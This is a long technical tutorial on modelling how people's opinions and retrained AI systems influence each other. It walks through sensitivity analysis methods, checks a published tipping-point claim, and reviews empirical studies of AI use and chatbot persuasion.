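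Fake accounts can influence people directly and through the training data of an AI that learns from their posts. In the listener-only naming game, suppose they write 8% of all posts and a fully retrained AI supplies 30% of the messages people hear. If the developer trains on every post, the effective minority is 8% and the old convention collapses. If the developer removes the fake accounts' posts from the training data, people hear them only in the other 70% of messages, so the effective minority falls to 5.6% and the old convention survives.

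## Running the sensitivity analysis

A sensitivity analysis measures how much a model's prediction changes when its assumptions change. Modellers often vary a parameter such as reliance but keep the updating rule fixed. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, found this habit throughout the literature on agent-based models, which simulate each person separately. They also cite a survey of two journals that found no serious sensitivity analysis in 76% to 88% of such papers from 2009 and 2010.

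### The two-camp results side by side

The table collects the gaps between the camps from the earlier sections. The camps are equal in size, reliance is 0.2 unless the row gives another value, and the developer retrains the AI every round. The last column adds a personal AI that repeats each user's current opinion back to them.

| Assumption about people | Shared AI, round 10 | Shared AI, long run | Personal AI, long run |
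|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.064 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Plain averaging, newcomers replace 2% per round | 0.10 | 0.056 | 0.6 |
| Plain averaging, reliance 0.4 for half and 0 for half | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| Averaging with a moving anchor | 0.24 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Averaging with a fixed anchor | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
| Naive Bayesian, each answer counts as new evidence | 0.17 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Informed Bayesian, repeated answers add nothing | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.6 |
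| Bounded confidence, bound 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Bounded confidence, bound 0.35 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Discounting, half the usual weight | 0.21 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Biased assimilation, $b=0.5$ | 0.29 | 0 | 1 |
| Biased assimilation, $b=2$ | 0.80 | 1 | 1 |
| Repulsion beyond 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Repulsion beyond 0.35 | 0.064 | 0 | 0.6 |

With a shared AI, the long-run gap can be anywhere from 0 to the maximum of 1. Changing the confidence bound by 0.1 moves the gap as much as switching from bounded confidence to plain averaging.

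The personal AI leaves the gap at 0.6 under every rule except biased assimilation. Under that rule, someone at 0.8 treats the answer as 80% support and 20% opposition, then gives the support extra weight. The resulting change in opinion has the same sign as $p^b-(1-p)^b$, which is positive for anyone above 0.5 whenever $b>0$. Even a mild bias of 0.5 therefore sends the camps to opposite extremes when each person has an echoing AI, although a shared AI would bring them together at the same bias.

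### Setting up the runs

The procedure below adapts the six steps that Borgonovo and colleagues recommend for agent-based models:

1. Fix the outcome and the horizon, meaning the number of rounds after which to measure it.
2. List the assumptions.
3. Treat the updating rule as one of the factors to vary.
4. Choose a range for every other factor.
5. Repeat each combination over several random seeds.
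6. Compute how much each factor contributes to the variation in the outcome.
7. Map where the outcome changes in kind.

The outcome should be a single number, because the most common sensitivity indices require one. *Why Model Credibility Isn't Enough* (2026) suggests using the maximum, minimum or average when a model produces a whole trajectory. For the loop, if the developer retrains four times a year, the gap after 40 rounds would suit a question about the next ten years.

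For long-run questions, the modeller has to check that opinions have stopped moving. After ten rounds, the moving anchor and mild biased assimilation still leave gaps of 0.24 and 0.29, which look like stable disagreement but later disappear. Running the model for twice as long would reveal this in both cases, but would miss the slow drift described earlier, in which the camps stay apart for nearly 200 rounds before the AI begins to attract them.

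#### Which assumptions to vary

Besides the updating rule and reliance, even the two-camp example assumes equal camps, equal training weights, a shared AI, immediate retraining, a closed population and a particular opinion scale. Each of these affected at least one result in the earlier sections.

Borgonovo and colleagues separate such assumptions from a model's principles, which a modeller cannot change without creating a different model. Here the principle is that people learn from an AI that learns from them. Changing the updating rule keeps this principle, so it belongs in the sensitivity analysis. Freezing the AI stops it from learning from people, so that run is better treated as a comparison case than as another variation. The distinction is not always clear, and Borgonovo and colleagues say that making it takes knowledge of the subject.

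To vary the updating rule alongside ordinary parameters, the modeller treats the alternative rules as levels of a categorical factor, like the treatments in an experiment. A full factorial design runs every combination of levels. Seven updating rules, three values of reliance, and two options each for the type of AI, retraining, turnover and camp sizes give 336 combinations, which are easy to run for a model as small as the two-camp example.

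Their test case was the Garbage Can Model, a simulation of organizations in which problems, solutions and decision-makers meet more or less by chance. They varied three rules and seven parameters in 11,664 combinations and ran each 100 times. The most influential factor was the rule for whether a hierarchy determines which problems people can consider. In every combination with this hierarchy, more opportunities to make a choice raised the share of decisions that solved a problem. Without the hierarchy, this happened in only 47% of combinations. Testing only the parameters would not have shown why the effect varied.

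Each factor should also change only one thing. Switching from the DeGroot model to the Deffuant-Weisbuch model changes both how many people a person hears at once and how the distance between opinions affects updating. Varying these separately lets the modeller tell which one matters.

#### Ranges

The ranges partly determine which factor appears important. Suppose people follow a bounded-confidence rule and reliance varies evenly from 0.1 to 0.4. If the bound varies evenly from 0.1 to 0.5, it accounts for about 98% of the variance in the gap after ten rounds, and reliance alone accounts for about 1%. If the bound varies only from 0.31 to 0.5, everyone always listens to the AI, so reliance accounts for all the variance. If the bound varies only from 0.1 to 0.29, neither factor has any effect.

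The same thing happens in larger models. Saves, Mastio and colleagues (2026), in *From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates*, explored a simulation of foxes and their prey with 13 parameters. In their first linear analysis, the share of grassland open to hunting explained 25.7% of the variance in which species survived. They then narrowed the ranges of three parameters to focus on conditions in which both species could survive, reducing the range for hunting from 0–100% to 0–30%. In the new linear analysis, hunting zones explained only 3.0%. Narrowing the ranges was reasonable for their purpose, but the first percentage measures the influence of hunting across the full ranges, and the second measures it only within the narrower ones.

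A range chosen for its round numbers or because it keeps the simulation well behaved has no such purpose. For reliance, a modeller can start from the experiments with AI described earlier. No such measurements exist for the confidence bound, so its range should be wide and extend to both sides of 0.3. Borgonovo and colleagues repeated their analysis with parameter ranges almost as wide as their model allowed, to check that the rules had not ranked highest merely because the original ranges were narrow.

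#### Random seeds

A random seed determines the chance events in a simulation, such as who meets whom. The two-camp example has no chance events, so one run per combination is enough. For models that do, Saves and colleagues estimate the number of runs from

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\,\sigma}{m}\right)^2$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs with different seeds and $m$ is the margin of error that the modeller will accept, at 95% confidence. The average over their parameter combinations was 20.58, so they used 20 seeds for each.

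An average can be far too low near a tipping point. If half the runs end in consensus, $\sigma$ for the share that reach consensus is 0.5, and a margin of 0.1 requires 96 runs. A small pilot can also miss the split. If 20% of runs end differently from the rest, five pilot runs still have about a one in three chance of all giving the same result, which would suggest that a single seed is enough.

A mean over such runs can describe an outcome that none of them produces. If the gap ends at 0 in half the runs and at 0.6 in the other half, the mean of 0.3 looks like moderate disagreement. Saves and colleagues avoid this in their later analysis by predicting the probability that both species survive. The equivalent for the loop would be the probability that the gap ends below, say, 0.05, along with a histogram of final gaps.

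### One-at-a-time tests and Morris screening

The simplest method starts from a baseline combination of assumptions and changes one factor at a time, holding the others fixed. A two-factor example shows how much the result can depend on the baseline. People either average or have a confidence bound of 0.25, and they consult either a shared AI or the echoing personal AI. The entries are long-run gaps.

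| | Shared AI | Personal AI | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Bounded confidence, bound 0.25 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Mean | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.45 |

If the baseline is bounded confidence with a personal AI, changing only the rule or only the AI leaves the gap at 0.6, so the modeller would conclude that neither factor matters. Either change raises the gap from 0 to 0.6 when the baseline is averaging with a shared AI, so both factors seem to matter enormously. The camps merge only when people average and also share an AI, and changing one factor at a time from the first baseline never produces that combination.

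Morris screening reduces this problem by repeating one-at-a-time changes from many randomly chosen baselines. Each change gives an elementary effect:

$$E_i=\frac{Y(x_1,\dots,x_i+\Delta,\dots,x_k)-Y(x_1,\dots,x_k)}{\Delta}$$

Here $Y$ is the outcome, $x_i$ is the factor that changes, and $\Delta$ is the size of the change. A switch between rules has no numerical size, so the modeller uses only the difference in the outcome. The mean of the absolute effects shows how influential a factor is, and their standard deviation shows how much its effect varies between baselines.

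In the small case, switching from averaging to bounded confidence has an effect of 0.6 with a shared AI and 0 with a personal one, so the mean and standard deviation are both 0.3. They are also both 0.3 for switching between the two types of AI. A large standard deviation is a sign that one factor's effect depends on the other factor. For a numerical factor, it can also mean that the effect depends on the factor's own starting value.

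Morris screening changes each factor once from each random starting point. With ten factors and 20 starting points, it needs only 220 runs, so it is a good way to discard factors that have no effect before using a more demanding method.

One-at-a-time tests are still useful for seeing how an output changes across a parameter's range. If a modeller raises the bound from 0.1 to 0.5 in small steps, with a shared AI and everything else fixed, the gap drops from 0.6 to 0 at a bound of 0.3. A single number for the bound's importance would not reveal the drop or where it occurs.

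### Sobol' indices

Sobol' indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol', divide the variance of the outcome between the factors. The first-order index is the share that factor $i$ explains on its own:

$$S_i=\frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(E[Y\mid X_i]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

To compute it, the modeller averages the outcome over all other factors for each value of $X_i$ and takes the variance of those averages. The total index also includes every interaction that involves the factor:

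$$S_{Ti}=\frac{E\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

where $X_{\sim i}$ stands for all factors except $i$. This is the share of variance that would remain, on average, if every other factor were known.

The small case takes only a few lines. The four gaps have a mean of 0.45, so their variance is

$$\frac{0.45^2+3\times0.15^2}{4}=0.0675$$

The mean gap is 0.3 under averaging and 0.6 under bounded confidence. Each is 0.15 from the overall mean of 0.45, so the variance of these means is 0.0225. The total variance is 0.0675, so the first-order index of the rule is 0.0225/0.0675, or one third. By symmetry, the index for the type of AI is also one third. The remaining third of the variance comes from the interaction between the two.

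To find the total index of the rule, the modeller holds the AI fixed and measures the remaining variance. With a shared AI, the gaps are 0 and 0.6, so the variance is 0.09. With a personal AI, both gaps are 0.6, so the variance is 0. The mean of these two variances is 0.045, and dividing it by the total variance of 0.0675 gives two thirds. The total index of the AI is also two thirds. Total indices can add up to more than 1, as they do here, because each includes the interaction between the rule and the AI.

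Both factors therefore matter a great deal, contrary to the result of the one-at-a-time test from the unlucky baseline. However, the indices measure shares of the variance, not its size. After one round, the gap is 0.48 when averaging is combined with a shared AI and 0.6 in the other three combinations. These gaps give exactly the same indices as the long-run gaps, although their variance is 25 times smaller. Reporting only the indices could therefore make a trivial variation look important.

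Sobol' indices also require the factors to vary independently. They may not do so in the loop, since people who rely heavily on AI may write more or less of its training text than others. Borgonovo and colleagues say that first-order indices still make sense when factors are related, but total indices become harder to interpret. They therefore also use measures that compare the whole distribution of outcomes instead of its variance. In their test case, all four measures ranked the same rule first.

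#### The weight given to each rule

The calculation gave each rule a weight of one half, but the results depend on how likely the modeller considers each rule, even if the rest of the model stays the same. If the modeller considers averaging 90% likely, the rule explains only 9% of the variance on its own and the type of AI explains 82%. If averaging is 10% likely, the rule explains 47% and the type of AI explains 5%.

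Weighting the rules equally gives an implausible rule as much influence as a well-supported one. Suppose the modeller adds repulsion beyond 0.25 as a third rule. With a shared AI, the gap is then 0, 0.6 or 1, depending on the rule, with a mean of 0.53. With a personal AI, it is always 0.6. If all three rules have equal weight, the first-order index for the type of AI falls from 33% to 1%, because the consensus under averaging almost cancels out the polarization under repulsion. The total index is still 51%, so a modeller who looked only at first-order indices would discard a factor that can determine whether the result is complete agreement or the largest possible disagreement.

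With a weight of 5% on repulsion and the rest divided equally, the first-order index for the AI is 24%. The experiments described earlier support a low weight on repulsion, since they found few shifts away from a source. Dai and Ye (2015), who work on models of water systems, describe the weights of rival models as measures of their plausibility. If the evidence doesn't support particular weights, a modeller can report the results for each rule separately.

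#### Parameters that only one rule has

The confidence bound is a parameter only of the bounded-confidence rule, and the anchor only of the anchored-averaging rule. The standard Sobol' method, however, assumes that every factor has a value in every run. A modeller who fills in a confidence bound for runs in which people update by averaging adds meaningless variation to the data.

Pianet, Lesquoy and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis of Decision Rules in an Agent-Based Agro-Ecological Model*, faced this problem in a simulation of wheat farming, where the size of a third dose of fertilizer matters only if the farmer applies three. They ran 5,000 combinations and used a measure of statistical dependence that excludes inactive parameters. Over all runs, the third dose accounted for 8.7% of the yield's dependence on the inputs, compared with 19.0% for the first dose and 20.6% for the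 second. When they corrected for how rarely the third dose occurs, it ranked highest of the three at 28.0%, followed by the second at 16.1% and the first at 6.6%.

Both rankings are legitimate, but the first covers all simulated farms and the second covers only those that apply the dose in question. In a study with seven equally weighted updating rules, the confidence bound would be active in only a seventh of the runs. It would look unimportant overall, even though it determines the outcome for people whose updating rule includes one.

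Another solution is to treat each rule and its parameters as a single factor. Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this for groundwater models in *An Efficient Quasi-Monte Carlo Method for Concurrent Estimation*. In these models, a process such as the refilling of an aquifer can have several rival descriptions with different parameters. Their indices have the same form as those above, but the factor is the choice of description together with its parameter values.

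In the small case, the updating rule and its bound, if it has one, count as a single input, the updating process. Suppose averaging and bounded confidence have equal weight, and the bound is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5. Half of the people with a bound then ignore the shared AI's first answer. The updating process explains 20% of the variance on its own and 40% with interactions, while the type of AI explains 60% and 80%. The name of the rule alone would explain about 7%, so most of what the updating process explains on its own depends on the value of the bound. An analysis with the bound fixed at 0.25 could not have shown this.

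### Emulators

Sobol' indices can require very many runs. The usual scheme, developed by the statistician Andrea Saltelli, takes $N(k+2)$ runs for $k$ factors and $N$ random samples. Ten factors and 1,000 samples require 12,000 runs, or 1.2 million with 100 seeds each. At one minute per run on a single processor, that would take more than two years. *SSRCA* (2025), a newer machine-learning method for agent-based models, uses Saltelli's scheme as its baseline.

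An emulator is a fast statistical model trained on a limited number of simulation runs to predict the results of others. *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice* (2025) recommends Sobol' indices when there are enough runs to build an accurate emulator. Its example uses 1,000 runs of a model of material strength. For some types of emulator, a formula gives the indices directly.

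After narrowing their parameter ranges, Saves and colleagues trained a neural network emulator on 13,000 runs to predict which species survive. A linear analysis of the same runs explained only 12.9% of the variance and attributed less than 0.1% to the energy that prey gain from eating. With the emulator, this parameter had a first-order index of 7.6% and a total index of 45.9%, the highest of any parameter. Interactions accounted for 69% of the variance.

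The emulator predicted 80.1% of outcomes correctly, while random variation between seeds limited any prediction to about 89.6%. Most of its mistakes were near the boundary between the survival of both species and the extinction of the predators. Emulators tend to be least reliable at such boundaries because they often smooth out sudden changes. If a modeller runs the two-camp example only at bounds of 0.2 and 0.4 and connects the results with a straight line, the predicted gap at 0.3 is 0.3, but the real gap is always either 0 or 0.6. New runs should therefore go where the emulator predicts a rapid change.

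### Where the outcome changes in kind

A map of outcomes shows details that an index averages out. For bounded confidence, *Continuous Opinion Dynamics under Bounded Confidence* (Lorenz, 2007) presents bifurcation diagrams, which plot the positions of the final opinion clusters against the confidence bound. The diagrams show the bound at which two clusters become one. Lorenz could calculate them from the density of opinions instead of from individual people, which removes the random variation between runs.

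With many factors, a decision tree can do a similar job by repeatedly splitting the runs at the factor value that best separates the outcomes. In the first set of runs by Saves and colleagues, the tree split at a hunting-zone share of about 31%. Above that share, both species usually died out if the hunting quota for prey was over 18%. A tree trained on the two-camp results with a shared AI would split at a confidence bound of 0.3.

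Near a boundary, even rounding in the computer's arithmetic can change the result. Hegselmann (2023), in *Bounded Confidence Revisited*, argues that modellers should use exact fractions for bounded-confidence models instead of the usual floating-point numbers, which are slightly rounded. In the two-camp example with a bound of exactly 0.3, both camps are 0.3 away from the AI's answer, so both should listen and meet at 0.5. In standard floating-point arithmetic, however, 0.5 minus 0.2 equals the computer's value for 0.3, while 0.8 minus 0.5 is larger by about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷, so only the lower camp moves. The retrained AI then answers 0.53, which is within both camps' bounds, and they meet there. With a frozen AI, the upper camp would never move, and a gap of 0.3 would remain.

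### Checking a claimed tipping point

When a model consists of a few equations, a modeller can often check a claimed tipping point without any simulation. Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, model the loop with three variables: human cognitive capacity $H$, the quality of the shared data $Q$ and the capability of the AI $M$. People's dependence on AI is $u$, between 0 and 1. With the linear relations that the paper uses in its simulations, the equations are

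$$\dot H=a(1-u)-buH+r_H$$

$$\dot Q=cH-d\alpha uM+r_Q$$

$$\dot M=eQ-f\beta\alpha uM+r_M$$

A dot means the rate of change over time. The letters $a$ to $f$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are positive constants, and the $r$ terms are outside inputs such as education and data curation. The term $\alpha uM$ represents contamination of the data by AI output.

Wu, Kang and colleagues claim that the system has a transcritical bifurcation, in which two fixed points meet and exchange stability. They say that a high-capability state is stable below a critical level of dependence $u_c$, beyond which it loses stability and the system converges to a low-diversity state.

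The first check is to count the fixed points by setting all three rates of change to zero. For any positive $u$, this gives

$$H^*=\frac{a(1-u)+r_H}{bu},\qquad M^*=\frac{cH^*+r_Q}{d\alpha u},\qquad Q^*=\frac{f\beta\alpha uM^*-r_M}{e}$$

Each formula has exactly one value, so there is one fixed point and no second one with which it could exchange stability.

The next check is whether this point ever becomes unstable. The Jacobian is the matrix of how each rate of change responds to each variable:

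$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-bu&0&0\\ c&0&-d\alpha u\\ 0&e&-f\beta\alpha u\end{pmatrix}$$

A fixed point is stable if all eigenvalues of this matrix have negative real parts, because small disturbances then die out. The zeros in the first row make $-bu$ one of the eigenvalues, which is negative. The other two are the eigenvalues of the lower right two-by-two block. Their sum is the block's trace, $-f\beta\alpha u$, which is negative, and their product is its determinant, $de\alpha u$, which is positive, so both have negative real parts. The fixed point is therefore stable at every positive level of dependence, and the claimed bifurcation does not follow from the equations.

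Dependence still has a large effect. With all constants at 1 and no outside inputs, data quality at the fixed point is $(1-u)/u$. It falls from 9 at $u=0.1$ to 4 at 0.2, 1 at 0.5 and 0.25 at 0.8. The decline is smooth, with no threshold at which the behaviour changes qualitatively.

The paper locates $u_c$ where its curve for $Q^*$ changes fastest. In the exact formula, the slope is proportional to $1/u^2$, so the curve is steepest at the lowest dependence plotted. Starting the plot at 0.05 instead of 0.1 would move the supposed threshold.

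The apparent regime of endless growth at low dependence has a similar explanation. With the same constants and $u=0.01$, cognitive capacity that starts at zero approaches 99, but after 50 units of time it has reached only 39 and is still rising. Growth continues forever only at $u=0$. The paper's use of forward Euler integration, which advances the equations in fixed time steps, can also produce misleading results. If the step is longer than $f\beta/(de)$, the simulated values move ever further from the fixed point even though the equations are stable.

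The three-variable model could have a real threshold if contamination had a ceiling. If contamination equals $uM/(1+M)$ instead of $\alpha uM$, with the other constants still at 1, it can never exceed $u$. When $(1-u)/u$ is larger than $u$, human contributions eventually outweigh even the maximum contamination, and data quality grows without limit. Otherwise the system settles at a stable fixed point. The threshold, at a dependence of about 0.62, comes entirely from the ceiling, which the linear version lacks.

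## Comparing predictions with data on real AI use

Most updating rules can produce a fall in diversity, so finding such a fall among real AI users does not show how those users change their minds. The rules' predictions differ more on who changes, how fast, and whether people change back when they stop using the AI.

### Six explanations for the same fall

Suppose the two-camp example has 200 people, and the variance of the opinions they tell the AI falls from 0.09 to 0.058. Each process in the table would produce exactly this fall. The last column applies if people stop using the AI after round 10 and don't talk to each other.

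| What happens | Who changes their mind | Variance, round 1 | Variance, round 10 | Variance long after people stop using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | Everyone | 0.058 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Averaging with fixed anchors | Everyone | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.090 |
| Informed Bayesian, repeated answers add nothing | Everyone | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| 36% of each camp adopt the AI's answer and the rest ignore it | 72 people | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
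| 300 newcomers join, all at 0.2 | Nobody | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Three quarters of the upper camp stop mentioning the topic | Nobody | 0.058 | 0.058 | 0.058 |

In the last two rows, 80% of the stated opinions come from the lower camp, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of the original 200 people would show that no one had, because the variance of their opinions would still be 0.09. Removing the AI would distinguish fixed anchors from informed Bayesian updating, because only people with fixed anchors would drift back to their original opinions.

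Detailed data reduce the identification problem described earlier but don't always solve it. In *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model*, Borile, Lenti and colleagues (2025) tried to recover the parameters of a Deffuant-Weisbuch model from data that the model itself had generated. They knew everyone's starting opinion, who met whom and which meetings changed opinions. With enough meetings, they could estimate the confidence bound accurately, but their estimate of how far people move when a meeting changes their opinions stayed too high. Estimating both parameters together sometimes gave several competing answers. Records of real AI use contain much less information than these simulated data.

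### The WildChat analysis

Qiu and colleagues ran the best-known test of the loop on real conversations, to see whether the diversity loss in their simulations also occurs among real users. They used WildChat, a dataset of 837,989 conversations from 167,062 users over about a year. The conversations come from a website that offered free access to OpenAI's GPT models to users who agreed to share their chats.

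A language model extracted 5,446,744 concepts, such as "environmental protection" and "world cup", from the conversations. The researchers grouped similar concepts into clusters, and those clusters into larger ones, to form a tree. Their main analysis covers only the concepts they call value-laden, which are the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

Their main measure, lineage diversity, is based on how far apart two randomly chosen concepts are in the tree:

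$$D=1-\frac{\log E\left[\,|T|/|T_{uv}|\,\right]}{\log |T|}$$

Here $|T|$ is the size of the whole tree, and $|T_{uv}|$ is the size of the smallest cluster that contains concepts $u$ and $v$. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, $D$ is 1 if no pair shares a cluster smaller than the whole tree, 0.5 if every pair's smallest shared cluster has 100 concepts, and 0 if all the concepts are identical.

The formula takes the average before the logarithm, so a few exact repeats can have a large effect on $D$. If one concept makes up a tenth of the messages, about 1% of pairs are identical, and $D$ is only about 0.5 even if all the other pairs are unrelated. Automated messages could easily cause such repeats. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that began with the same 75 characters as more than 75 others. Most of the removed conversations came from people using the site as a free service for their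 own software.

#### Trends and version changes

The overall trends were mixed. The diversity of value-laden concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the rise may come from users learning to use the AI for more purposes. Across all concepts, diversity fell with both models.

They also tested whether the trend changed when the website switched to a new version of a model. This method, a regression kink design, looks for a sudden change in the slope of a trend. In its simplest form, the equation is

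$$D(t)=c_0+c_1t+c_2\max(0,\,t-t_0)$$

where $t_0$ is the date of the switch and $c_2$ is the change in slope. The reasoning is that most other influences on diversity change gradually, so a sudden bend at $t_0$ probably has something to do with the new version.

On the main measure, the slope of diversity over time decreased significantly at all three switches the data cover. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo switch, however, only two of six combinations of measure and data gave a significant decrease, and one pointed towards an increase. A decrease in slope means only that diversity started to fall faster or rise more slowly, although Qiu and colleagues describe the results as sudden drops in diversity.

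A kink also doesn't show that the AI learned from its users. In the two-camp example, retraining causes no kink because every version answers 0.5. But if a better version raises reliance from 0.1 to 0.2, the gap between the camps starts to shrink by 20% a round instead of 10%. This kink would appear even if the developer had never trained the AI on anything its users said.

#### Following individual users

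A shift in who uses the site could also change the trend, so the researchers ran six regressions that followed heavy users over time, each covering 181 to 272 users. In all six, version changes were associated with lower diversity, but only two estimates were statistically significant, with p-values of 0.030 and 0.035. The p-value for the main measure was 0.070. Neither significant result would remain so after a standard correction for running six tests, which requires a p-value below about 0.008, although that correction is strict for measures that overlap as much as these do.

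Qiu and colleagues call their evidence preliminary. They could not rule out every other influence that changes over time, and they are not certain why diversity fell after new versions. They recommend randomized experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Prompts are not beliefs

A clear fall in the diversity of WildChat messages would not show that people's beliefs had become more alike. A supporter and an opponent of gun control may both ask about "gun control", which the tree counts as the same concept. If the two sides came to agree completely but kept asking about the same topics, lineage diversity would not change. But it would fall if users stopped discussing religion with the chatbot and asked only about politics, even if their beliefs stayed the same.

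Trends in such data can also come from new users. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, followed about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot for up to six months in 2024. Across all users, requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6% of tasks. Individuals changed much less, and the population trends came mostly from newcomers with different habits. The study measured how people used the chatbot, not their beliefs, but newcomers could change the diversity of users' messages in the same way.

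Hicke and Tomlinson also compared Copilot with a larger version of WildChat and found that WildChat users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. This is a problem for the analysis by Qiu and colleagues, which assumes that WildChat resembles GPT use in general. They make this assumption because they don't know whether OpenAI trained on the WildChat conversations.

### What chatbots show people

In *What and Whose Knowledge?*, a study led by the University of Copenhagen, Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025) measure the AI side of the loop, the answers people receive. They asked 27 language models about 155 topics, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. They then split the answers into about 70 million claims and grouped those with the same meaning. Their diversity measure, the exponential of entropy, is an effective number of claims, similar to the effective number of opinions.

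The top 40 Google results for each topic scored 3,110 on average, while GPT-5, the most diverse model in the study, scored 2,621, so web search was at least 18.7% more diverse than any model in the study. *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), the University of Copenhagen's press release for the study, says GPT-5 is at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the same scores make it about 16% less varied. The study also compared 40 web pages with the answers to 200 prompts, and most people read only a few of either.

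In most model families, newer models gave more diverse answers than older ones. This is evidence against a simple loop in which every retraining makes the AI's answers less diverse, though newer models also differ in many other ways. Access to web pages also made answers more diverse, but Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-generated text comes to dominate those pages.

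Predicting the diversity of people's beliefs from the diversity of AI answers requires an updating rule. In the two-camp example, the shared AI gives both camps the same answer, yet they can end up anywhere from full agreement to opposite extremes, depending on the rule.

### A study of 1.8 million exchanges

In the conference abstract *Algorithmic Persuasion in Human–LLM Interactions*, Sarma and Rajan try to measure changes of opinion directly from conversations. They combine WildChat with three other public datasets, totaling about 1.8 million exchanges between some 400,000 users and 35 language models. They report that users' expressed opinions shift during conversations, and that opinions swing back and forth in more than half of the longer ones. They also report that individual opinions become more varied, while the population as a whole settles into fewer clusters.

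These results are hard to use for choosing a rule because the researchers infer opinions from the wording of successive messages. A user who asks about a policy's drawbacks and then its benefits may seem to change sides without doing so. Measurement error can also look like oscillation. If someone's opinion never changes but each score contains independent random error, the second of three successive scores will be the highest or lowest two thirds of the time. The datasets also have no baseline without AI influence, because every conversation includes an assistant's replies.

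### Following people's beliefs for weeks

Studies that repeatedly ask the same people about their beliefs avoid most of these problems. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) had 770 Italians discuss climate change, maths anxiety or health misinformation with a chatbot once a week for four weeks. Participants' conviction in their initial position was fairly stable, although some people were much more open to persuasion than others. This fits an anchor, but also low reliance or a narrow confidence bound. The study had no comparison group without a chatbot and relied on participants' own reports of how much they had changed their minds, which may be inaccurate.

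The most informative study so far is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), a field experiment that gave 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against their view on universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. This moved their opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. In another group, a single openly persuasive conversation at the end of the study moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations.

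Much of the difference arose because the topic rarely came up. About 40% of the people given the covertly persuasive chatbot never saw it mention basic income, even after the researchers added news stories and suggested questions to encourage such conversations. In most models of the loop, everyone hears the AI's view on the topic in every round.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the covert chatbot moved people by about 0.0125 in eight weeks, and the open conversation moved them by about 0.12. If the AI argued for a position of 1 and a person started at 0.2, these shifts would imply reliances of about 0.016 and 0.15. With plain averaging, the gap in the two-camp example would take nearly seven years to halve at a reliance of 0.016 per eight weeks, compared with about nine months at the usual reliance of 0.2 and four rounds a year.

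The experiment is less informative about whether influence accumulates. Weekly surveys showed no clear growth in the effect, and people whose earlier conversations offered more openings for the topic were no more persuaded. But if the effect were proportional to the number of persuasive conversations, a person one standard deviation higher in expected exposure would have moved only about 0.01 standard deviations more. The 95% confidence interval for the measured difference, −0.045 to 0.038, includes both this value and zero, so the data are consistent with either accumulation or no accumulation.

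#### Whether the change lasts

Before the main experiment, Velez and colleagues also ran a smaller test, in which they paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either praised it or gave a balanced view. The favourable chatbot raised opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and 0.101 remained three weeks later. An anchor could explain the partial fading, but the later estimate is too imprecise to rule out the full persistence that plain averaging predicts. Three weeks may also be too short for a weak anchor to return people's opinions fully to where they started.

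Evidence suggests that people's ideas remain more alike after they stop using AI. *Doom Researching* (2026) cites de Rooij and Biskjaer's meta-analysis of 19 studies, which found that AI use makes people's ideas slightly more alike. In an experiment in *When ChatGPT is gone* (2024), people who had used ChatGPT for creative tasks still had more similar ideas than a control group 30 days after they stopped, although they were no longer more creative. People have little reason to defend their first ideas in a creative task, so the anchor may be much weaker there than for political opinions.

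Researchers can also take AI away from people who already use it. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, studied 625 ChatGPT users and blocked more than thirty AI assistants for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. They measured loneliness and social life, not beliefs, but the same method could test whether opinions return to where they were before people used AI. Participants who had gone without AI for two weeks still reported using it less two weeks after regaining access, so a study of anchors should measure opinions before restoring access.

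### A field experiment that could separate the rules

Conversation logs show how people behave naturally, but as *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, researchers cannot design them to reveal causes. An experiment could combine methods that researchers have already used separately:

1. Survey the same people every month on several contested questions. Ask for their opinions and confidence directly, whether or not they have discussed the questions with an AI.
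2. Randomly give them a shared AI, a personal AI or no AI. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, have already compared personalized and non-personalized chatbots in a five-day trial with 992 people.
3. Schedule open conversations about the questions. On some of them, have the AI take a position at a randomly chosen distance from the person's own.
4. On the other questions, divide users of the shared AI into separate communities, and have each community's AI report its members' average opinion. Retrain some of these AIs every week on what their members say, and freeze the rest.
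5. After six months, take the AI away from a random half of the participants and survey everyone for another three months.

With monthly surveys, researchers would not mistake newcomers or silence for a change of mind. The varied distances would again test for confidence bounds and repulsion, and the withdrawal would test for anchors. The conversations need to be open because covert influence is too weak to follow over time. At the precision of the basic income experiment, a study would need about 5,600 people to reliably detect an effect of 0.034 standard deviations, and about 22,500 to detect the remaining effect if half of it faded.

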